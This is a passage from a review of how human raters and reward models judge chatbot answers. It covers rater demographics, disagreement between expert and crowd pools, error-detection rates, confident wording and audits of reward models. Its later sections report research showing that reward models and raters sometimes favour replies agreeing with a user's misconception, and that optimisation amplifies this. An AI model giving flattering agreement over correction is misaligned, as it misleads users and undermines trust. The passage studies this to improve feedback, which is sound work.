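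*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured raters' beliefs directly. In two online studies, conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A pool that matches the population by race and sex could still give skewed ratings of such posts if recruitment attracted people with particular beliefs.

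### How little demographics predict about one rater

You may learn almost nothing about a particular person from a difference between group averages. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how a given rater would label a given text. They combined five datasets, including DICES and parts of POPQUORN, for a total of about 148,000 labels from 2,614 US raters.

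Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education somewhat improved the model's predictions on new texts when it had been trained on that rater's other labels. Adding an anonymous identification number improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the number alone. Demographics gave almost no improvement for raters who were not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement for known raters came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the demographic description had identified them as individuals.

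Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *PluriHarms* using a different method. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, many of them chosen to be borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that the design limits how much traits can explain, since most of the variation lies between requests.

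Different groups sometimes give similar ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Their tendency to choose actions that expressed a given trait was similar in every demographic group the researchers recorded.

But a characteristic that explains little of the variation in ratings can still change the majority verdict. Suppose that a pool divides into two equal groups, that ratings follow a bell curve, and that group membership explains 2.3% of the variation. The two group averages then differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, and 44% of one group and 56% of the other would call a borderline request harmful. Knowing a rater's group would barely help predict their answer, yet a company that hired from only one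 group could get the opposite majority verdict from one that hired only from the other. The same gap would not change the verdict on clear-cut requests.

Demographic balance is therefore a weak guarantee against blind spots. It can correct a skew in the pool's average ratings on contested questions, but it gives little reason to expect any particular rater to notice a particular fault. In these studies, a rater's past labels predicted their future labels much better than their demographics did.

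### PRISM: more countries but no shared answers

In DICES and PluriHarms, people judged material that researchers had selected. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 people born in 75 countries choose what to discuss with chatbots. They asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile with the participant's demographics, a description of their values, and what they said they wanted from a chatbot. PRISM also includes US and UK samples matched to each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender.

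Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on which participants they counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some movement of this kind is due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different orders among the top ten models.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone else. When only men chose, the US population tended to get a model it rated lower than the one a representative sample would have picked. When only White people chose, the population's average rating went up slightly, but people who were not White were worse off. No model was the first choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared beside three others.

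PRISM can't show how two people would rate the same reply, because each participant rated only their own conversations. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask about aliens more often and GPT-4 is bad at the subject, so men appear to dislike GPT-4. To reduce this problem, they searched for clusters of nearly identical opening messages from different people. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People within such clusters still had different preferences, but they had not necessarily seen the same replies.

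In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy mattered a great deal to them. But how important they said a quality was in general correlated only weakly with how important they said it had been in a particular choice. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences between conversations, models or questions. Even so, when raters say in a survey that they value truth, their answers may not describe how they choose.

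A more recent dataset has the overlap that PRISM lacks. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected about 233,000 comparisons from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. They also point out that in any dataset of this kind, raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow.

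In a separate survey of 15,000 people in those five countries, Zhang and colleagues offered answers written to reflect different values, and participants' choices varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets from one model included a traditional answer. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

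The same limit applies to errors that both answers share. If both recommend the same wrong dose, even pharmacists can't penalize the mistake by choosing between them.

### Experts and crowd raters on the same comparisons

The DICES conversations also have labels from Google's in-house trust and safety experts. One expert labeled each conversation, and a group of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

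The result may be lopsided because crowd raters miss dangers that experts see. The counting rule may also explain part of it, since a majority vote labels a conversation safe even if 45 of 104 raters flag it. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter standard to faults that both groups saw. The majority labels aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the individual ratings in DICES would at least show how large the minority was.

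For ordinary chatbot answers, the most direct comparison comes from *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which analyzes MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two expert raters judged each comparison on a five-point scale, which Jha reduced to three labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. Few other datasets would have worked. Jha also tried NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, but its public version has only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

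The two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. When a pool's two raters split, an arbitrary rule decides its "majority" label, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these. The two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and on another 14.4% one pool picked a winner and the other called a tie.

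Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which raters agree are probably easier than the rest. Whether it is a minimum depends on how split pools are counted. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the pools chose opposite winners 29.8% of the time under one tie-breaking rule, but only 2.5% of the time if every split counts as a tie. Figures were similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the two pools were the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited. On 246 sets of answers where each pool was unanimous, the two pools gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

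Despite these differences, the experts and the crowd ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons, and most reversals that helped a model were offset by others that hurt it. Switching from one pool to the other changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

### Why a longer ranking would change

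Two neighboring models in a ranking swap places if a change of rater pool moves their win rates, relative to each other, by more than the gap between them. According to Jha, this relative movement has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The smallest gap in the MultiPref ranking was 0.8 points, and that pair had a 38% chance of swapping but did not. The largest gap was 11.1 points, far too wide for a change of pool to close.

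Adding models to the ranking crowds them together. Jha calculated what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about a third | 99.97% |

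The third column follows from Jha's figures if the movements have a bell-shaped distribution. Ten models form nine neighboring pairs, and the chance that none of them swaps is roughly 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 14%. The calculation assumes that changing the pool affects each model independently, but six models are too few to check this properly. When Jha resampled the actual comparisons, at least one of the six models moved in 28% of trials, which matches the first row. Public rankings often list dozens of models, some of them separated by fractions of a point.

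A stable ranking of models is weak evidence of what a reward model would learn from each pool, because a reward model does not simply average each model's wins. Jha suggests that reward models inherit the disagreement over individual comparisons, but did not train any to test this. Reversals with no pattern would partly cancel out in reward model training too, as random errors do. They would matter more if they followed some feature of the answers, for example if crowd raters preferred the more assured answer and experts the more accurate one. The reversal rate doesn't show whether the reversals followed such a pattern.

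Jha used three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref comparisons, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures count only comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

The agreement rate that a developer reports between an AI judge and humans therefore depends partly on which humans they hired. It is not known why the judges lean toward the crowd. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels, but withdrew the explanation because the most erratic judge leaned furthest toward the crowd, the opposite of what it predicts. The judges may have learned from crowd raters' preferences, but Jha did not test this. The order of the two answers influenced the verdicts more than the choice of pool did. Swapping the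 order reversed between 24% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters who score the same answer differently from one occasion to the next add disagreement unrelated to their group. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that some raters have no real opinion to report, found examples in PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

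Such differences can arise even when the rater had an opinion. PRISM participants saw several replies side by side, so a greeting might look good beside a refusal and dull beside a livelier greeting. The two reactor requests also use different technical terms, and a blind spot, such as not knowing what boron does in a reactor, may have kept a rater from recognizing the danger in one of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of harm verdicts in PluriHarms, but they give a smaller number for that step in their more detailed account. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, first from all raters and then from the more consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or about 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28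 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine both comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of consistency is also open to question. For each rater, they calculated how much the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. But requests within a theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions tends to look less consistent than one who gives both 90, although the first may have read more carefully. The half of raters who were more consistent by this measure gave higher harm scores on average. This could mean that unstable raters are too lenient, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or that some raters react to the theme and others to the details.

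Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of whatever the measure captures, so a developer could not easily screen for it when recruiting raters.

Asking people the same question twice is a cleaner test of whether their ratings are consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time, though with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

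A rater who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). That much noise could produce a result like Jha's without any difference between pools. Suppose four such raters share a favorite and are split into two pairs to judge the same comparison. When both pairs are unanimous, they would pick opposite winners 11% of the time, slightly more than the 9.2% Jha found between experts and the crowd.

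MultiPref's raters may be more consistent than the calculation assumes, so it doesn't show that the two pools had the same preferences, but it does mean that the reversal rate alone can't establish a difference. MultiPref has only two raters of each kind per comparison, so it can't measure how often two unanimous pairs of experts would contradict each other. The AI judges' greater agreement with the crowd is better evidence of a real difference, because two equally noisy pools with the same preferences would not produce it.

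Raters may also change over a long session. DICES records when each rater judged each of the 350 conversations and how long each rating took. Researchers could use these records to check whether raters flag fewer problems as they go on, which would be a simple form of the shifts in a rater's state that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

### Disagreement does not show who is right

When two groups label the same answers differently, the labels a developer gets depend on which group it hires. The labels alone don't show which group noticed more. The experts' labels in MultiPref can't simply be taken as correct, because the experts disagreed with each other half the time. Official answers can also be wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 reading questions on which the crowd's combined answer had not fully matched the official one, and in eight cases the crowd was right and the official answer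 was wrong.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different values, in which case neither group is mistaken. Google's experts can settle whether a reply breaks Google's policy, because they help define it, but not whether a joke about a religion is hateful.

Agreement among raters doesn't prove that they caught every error, because all four raters on a MultiPref comparison may have missed the same one. To find out which raters notice an error, researchers have to know beforehand that it is there.

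## Rating experiments in which the errors are known

When a researcher knows that one of two answers gives dangerous advice, a rater who accepts that advice as sound is mistaken, whatever their taste in style. Researchers can then count how often raters catch errors and compare the results across kinds of error and rater. These counts provide the detection share required for the formal models.

To get answers with known errors, researchers can plant the errors themselves, which lets them control the number and severity but may produce mistakes unlike those of a real model. They can also have careful readers search ordinary answers for errors, but then they know only about the errors those readers found.

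A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that raters wrongly flag. Someone who flags half of all answers at random catches about half of the errors. What an experiment measures also depends on the question raters are asked. "Is this accurate?" tests whether they can find an error when they look for one. Asking which answer is better is closer to what raters do in RLHF, but a rater may notice an error and still choose the answer that contains it.

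### Crowd raters and obvious factual errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited them by hand where needed. Half of them had about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Answers with "major" errors had about three each. One such answer, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

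On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 US workers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, each with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, although none were specialists in the subjects and the questions didn't require specialists.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every version starts at 1000. These are some of the scores for overall quality:

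| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

The crowd scored long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, so the flawed answer should win 58% of comparisons if ties count as half a win. In the medical example, training with that win rate raised the flawed reply from 10% of answers to 36%. Based on the experts' scores, the correct answer should win 69% of comparisons. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, the extra 50 words raised the crowd's scores by 93 points, while major errors lowered them by only 33 points in short answers and 66 in long ones. The extra words raised the experts' scores by 154 points, but major errors lowered them by 197 points in short answers and 270 in long ones.

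The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often raters noticed the major errors, assuming that raters who miss the errors choose evenly between answers of equal length and that raters who notice them still pick the flawed answer 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, the crowd noticed the major errors in about 12% of judgments of short answers and 24% of judgments of long ones. The experts noticed them in about 64% and 81%, respectively.

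The difference between the groups may have more to do with care than with expertise, since doubting that ten cups of coffee relieve stress takes no special knowledge. Crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, while experts took about two minutes per comparison. The expert scores are also imprecise. With as few as 28 expert comparisons per version, a gap of 50 points between two versions could easily be chance, though gaps of 197 and 270 are harder to explain that way.

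Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowd still scored short correct answers (963) almost the same on accuracy as short answers with several major errors (955). The change did help GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge. GPT-4 had scored long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones on overall quality, 1206 to 1096, but it scored them lower on accuracy, 993 to 1158. In its written explanations, it sometimes identified errors in an answer and favored that answer anyway, so better detection alone would not have fixed those verdicts.

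### Confident wording

Length can make up for an error in a rater's eyes, and an assured tone may too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, secretly instructed five language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowd raters marked errors in the answers, a second scored overall quality, and a third scored how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

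The crowd reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for hesitant ones. Crowd raters marked factual errors more often in hesitant answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer errors in the hesitant ones. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who relied on the crowd would have concluded that hesitancy made the models less accurate.

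Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, because better answers may also sound more assured. The comparison of error rates is stronger evidence, but it depends on labels from researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they judge particular faults. As an attention check, they showed some raters an answer to the wrong question. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question. So when raters flag an error, they may only be expressing dislike of the answer. They could also overlook errors in an answer they like.

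Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that trust in a chatbot's medical advice depended mainly on whether the advice was accurate, and that tone had little effect. Their 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, were adults who read 15 replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. But participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was meant to be tentative, so the experiment may not have varied tone enough to test its effect.

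Five of the replies gave wrong advice. The share of participants who recognized it as wrong ranged from 42% for the chest pain and headache replies to 77% for the heartburn reply, and averaged 58%. On average, 23% thought the wrong advice was accurate, and the rest were neutral. Participants also doubted correct advice 14% of the time. Their confidence in their own understanding of health information was not significantly associated with how much they trusted the replies.

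These detection rates may be too high. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the wrong reply was always the second of three about the same complaint. Participants had therefore just read a correct reply to compare it with. The researchers decided which replies were accurate, without having a clinician check them.

### Professionals miss errors too

Doctors should be better than the public at spotting bad medical advice, but they may miss it during routine work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions.

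Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 20 doctors failed, on average, to fix two thirds of the flawed drafts of patient messages. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor fixed all four drafts. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged, and sent others after making edits that left the error in place.

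The two experiments used different errors and different tasks, so the doctors' lower rate (33%, against 58% for the lay participants) doesn't show that medical training makes people worse at finding errors. The lay participants had to say whether each reply was accurate, while the doctors were working through an inbox. Preference comparison may be more like the inbox task, because raters have many items to finish and most contain no serious error.

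Experts also miss errors when checking is the whole task. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong scores among an AI judge's scores for teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts objected to 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. Yet they rarely changed their own ratings of the videos, even when they recognized the AI's score was wrong.

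In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of them, but also found three that the evaluator had missed. If the researchers had treated the human's list as complete, they would have counted those three correct findings as false alarms.

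Human checking can work well under other conditions. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes may be able to compare the text with their memory of the conversation or a recording of it, while a rater who reads a chatbot's answer usually has nothing comparable. The review also found that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

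Some errors do require special knowledge to notice. For *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification with three planted faults. All three noticed the ethical fault, a surveillance feature with a hidden opt-out. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let attackers insert commands into a database. Nobody clearly identified the third fault, a contradiction between real-time and batch data processing, though the programmer raised a related concern. Three people are too few to estimate detection rates, but the result shows how a rater pool could reliably penalize an ethical fault and still miss a security flaw.

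### Dismissive replies and the question of who is the expert

It is less clear who can judge whether a reply's tone is wrong. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a varying number of crowd raters and three language models judge 200 conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. People wrote all the supportive replies.

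One set of conversations had ratings for both dismissing and validating emotions. In 48% of the conversations with replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowd raters, one called it validating, one said it encouraged the person to say more, one said it showed understanding, and one called it dismissive.

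The 48% figure counts conversations, not individual judgments. Each conversation typically had three crowd raters, so if they erred independently, an error rate of about one judgment in five would produce that figure. But the crowd raters were also more generous, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd raters gave people credit for good intentions, while experts judged their words. In another set of conversations, crowd raters were less consistent than the experts even after an hour of training. Averaging several crowd ratings didn't close the gap either.

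A chatbot trained to produce what this crowd liked might learn to sound kind while brushing people off. That conclusion assumes that the experts were right, which the same study gives a reason to doubt. For some conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood, validated or cared for they felt. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Median agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

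Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. Experts in communication can judge whether a reply follows the principles of their field, but the person who received it knows better whether it helped them feel understood. A pool of experts could therefore have its own blind spot, for replies that follow the principles but don't help people feel understood.

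### Cultural errors

Some mistakes are easiest to see for people who live in the culture an answer describes. In a story set in Indonesia, a language model used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers would associate a sudden smell of jasmine with death and spirits. The passage contains no false statement for a fact-checker to look up.

*JuICE* (2026) collected such errors from 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native raters and two AI models independently marked errors in each text. Native raters then reviewed the proposed errors, and the dataset contains only the 7,470 that all the reviewers accepted.

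When the researchers tested ten AI models as judges, none caught more than 48% of the errors that native raters had found. The six best judges did relatively well on grammar and on false facts about a culture, but across the whole dataset they caught only 19% to 31% of cases where a text left out essential cultural context. People who review medical notes can also find omissions hard to catch.

The native raters missed many errors too. They marked an average of 2.9 errors in each Bengali text, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. Native raters who reviewed Gemini's list accepted about 91% of it. Across all countries and languages, they accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that AI models proposed, but only 64% to 87% of those proposed by another native rater.

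One explanation is that native raters recognize many more errors than they find unaided, as designers of error-finding tools hope. But they may also have accepted some doubtful claims because they came with an explanation. The AI models' proposals may have fared better than those of other native raters because the models concentrated on grammar and facts, where a reviewer can easily confirm a mistake.

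*JuICE* had no human raters from outside each country, so it doesn't show how many of these errors outsiders would have missed. The makeup of its rater pools shows that "native rater" can be too broad a category. Nine of the ten Korean raters were women and eight were under 25, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men. An expression that only older Koreans find disrespectful might never have entered the dataset, because people much like the first rater had to confirm each error. The researchers acknowledge that, because they recruited mainly from universities, the dataset may overrepresent errors that young and educated people notice.

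### Detection rates compared

The experiments measured detection in different ways, so the figures below show how widely rates vary but can't rank the groups of raters.

| Fault | Who judged | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several major factual errors in a general answer | Crowd raters | Roughly 12–24%, inferred from choices | Wu and Aji |
| The same errors | People with master's degrees | Roughly 64–81%, inferred from choices | Wu and Aji |
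| Wrong medical advice | Lay people | 58%, with 14% false alarms | Denecke and Gabarron |
| Errors and omissions in drafts to patients | Primary care doctors | About 33% | PcMED Project |
| Wrong scores for teaching videos | Experts | 44%, with 10% false alarms | *EduPanel* |
| Security flaw in a software specification | One programmer, two psychologists | Programmer only | *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* |
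| Cultural and language errors that native raters had found | AI judges | At most 48% | *JuICE* |

Only the first two rows compare two groups on the same errors under the same instructions, and the better-educated group noticed far more of the errors. The other rows suggest that a professional qualification doesn't guarantee a high rate of catching errors. A pool that caught errors as often as the doctors did would be almost exactly at the break-even point of one third in the medical example.

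These rates may also fall during training, since Wen and colleagues found that raters made more mistakes judging a model after RLHF than before.

### What raters believe about the model

Two raters who see the same thing may choose differently because they have different beliefs about how well the model will perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly has good reason to prefer the short road. If the trained car turns out to be less reliable, it could follow that preference and drive off the cliff.

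To test whether beliefs affect choices, the researchers asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Every video showed legal driving, but in one video of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for mistakes. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

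People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis used only choices that participants said they were extremely confident about, so the results may not apply to the hesitant choices common in preference data.

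This experiment had no hidden errors, so it doesn't show whether trust makes raters less likely to notice them. A rater who thinks a chatbot is usually right could plausibly check less. In the simulation with patient messages, 90% of the 20 doctors called the AI drafts trustworthy, and the group missed most of the errors. But too few of the doctors doubted the drafts to show whether distrust would have helped.

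Knowing that a machine wrote an answer may also make raters more suspicious of it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* cites research in which doctors rated AI answers to medical questions above those of human doctors when they didn't know who had written them. It also cites work in which people became more reserved about content once they knew it came from AI. General suspicion might lead raters to reject more correct answers as well as more errors.

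Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limits before they start. Anthropic's experience with broken links suggests that a warning may not be enough.

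## Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers can rarely ask the people who labeled an existing dataset what they noticed, but they can study the labels and the reward models trained on them. In a regression, researchers describe each answer by features such as length or politeness, then estimate how much each feature raised the chance that raters chose the answer. In a controlled comparison, they write pairs of answers that differ in one feature and check which answer a reward model scores higher.

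A regression uses the actual raters' choices. But features tend to occur together (detailed answers are usually longer, for example), and a regression can separate only those that someone has measured. Controlled pairs isolate a feature better, and a computer can score thousands of them with little effort. However, they test the reward model, whose biases may not have come from the raters.

### What predicted raters' choices in Anthropic's data

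An early regression of this kind appears in Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features. GPT-4 judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, which was more assertive, and which agreed better with what the user believed. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted

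P(A beats B) = sigmoid(w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + w23 × f23)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap replaced by a weighted sum of feature differences. Each weight estimates how much a feature matters when the other 22 are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons set aside for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, which suggests that the 23 features captured most of what the large model had learned about these raters.

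Having more of any one feature, with the rest equal, changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but between answers that GPT-4 rated equally truthful, the raters still tended to favor the one that agreed more with the user. These patterns persisted when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time, or one feature at a time.

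A win rate only six points above chance can still matter after optimization. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At the optimization strength of 5 used in the medical example, that gap would raise a trait from 10% of answers to about 27%.

It is less clear how much of this is sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. By that definition, an answer suggesting lentil recipes to a vegetarian agrees better than one suggesting chicken, and raters ought to prefer it. The weight for agreement therefore reflects both this kind of good service and flattery.

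The control for truthfulness also depends on GPT-4. If a rater and GPT-4 both missed an error, the regression treated the wrong answer as being as truthful as a correct one. The regression can show that raters preferred agreement, but it is poorly suited to finding factual errors they overlooked.

The raters in Anthropic's project also wrote the prompts, so "the user's beliefs" were often the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons a rater might favor agreement. The rater may like answers that sound supportive, whatever they think of the claim, or they may share the user's misconception and believe the agreeing answer is correct. Only the second is a failure to notice an error, and the regression can't separate the two.

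### How reward models score agreement

Sharma and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For each of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, they prepared three replies to a user who stated it. One briefly corrected the user, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third agreed persuasively. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

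The agreeing reply scored higher than the brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Much of that advantage probably came from the agreeing reply's greater detail, because the brief correction gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest group of misconceptions, agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd raters, who could not look anything up, compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. Like the reward model, they usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. This similarity does not show that the reward model inherited its raters' weakness, because the researchers defined a "hard" misconception as one that Claude 2 assigned a high probability of being true. A reward model built from a similar language model could get these wrong because it lacked the knowledge, even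 if its raters had labeled every such comparison correctly.

Shapira and colleagues measured the same tendency in public reward models. They took questions with known answers and had a simulated user either tentatively suggest a wrong answer or challenge the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored all 128. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing replies minus the average score of the correcting ones.

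Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but the tilt was positive, meaning agreement scored higher, on roughly 30–40%. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the chatbot than when they made a tentative suggestion. Results were similar across question sets and reward models. The 30–40% figure includes every positive tilt, however small, so it doesn't measure how strongly the reward models favored agreement.

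Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, and the tilt predicted the results. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on the others.

They regard a tilt of this kind as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", meaning that raters' preferences produced it. That follows from their theorems, which assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any preference. Real reward models are trained on limited comparisons and can't represent every preference, so the tilt may not come from the raters.

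### Whose opinions and language score well

Other audits have looked for differences between groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer. Elle then compared these percentages with the real answers of 60 groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical).

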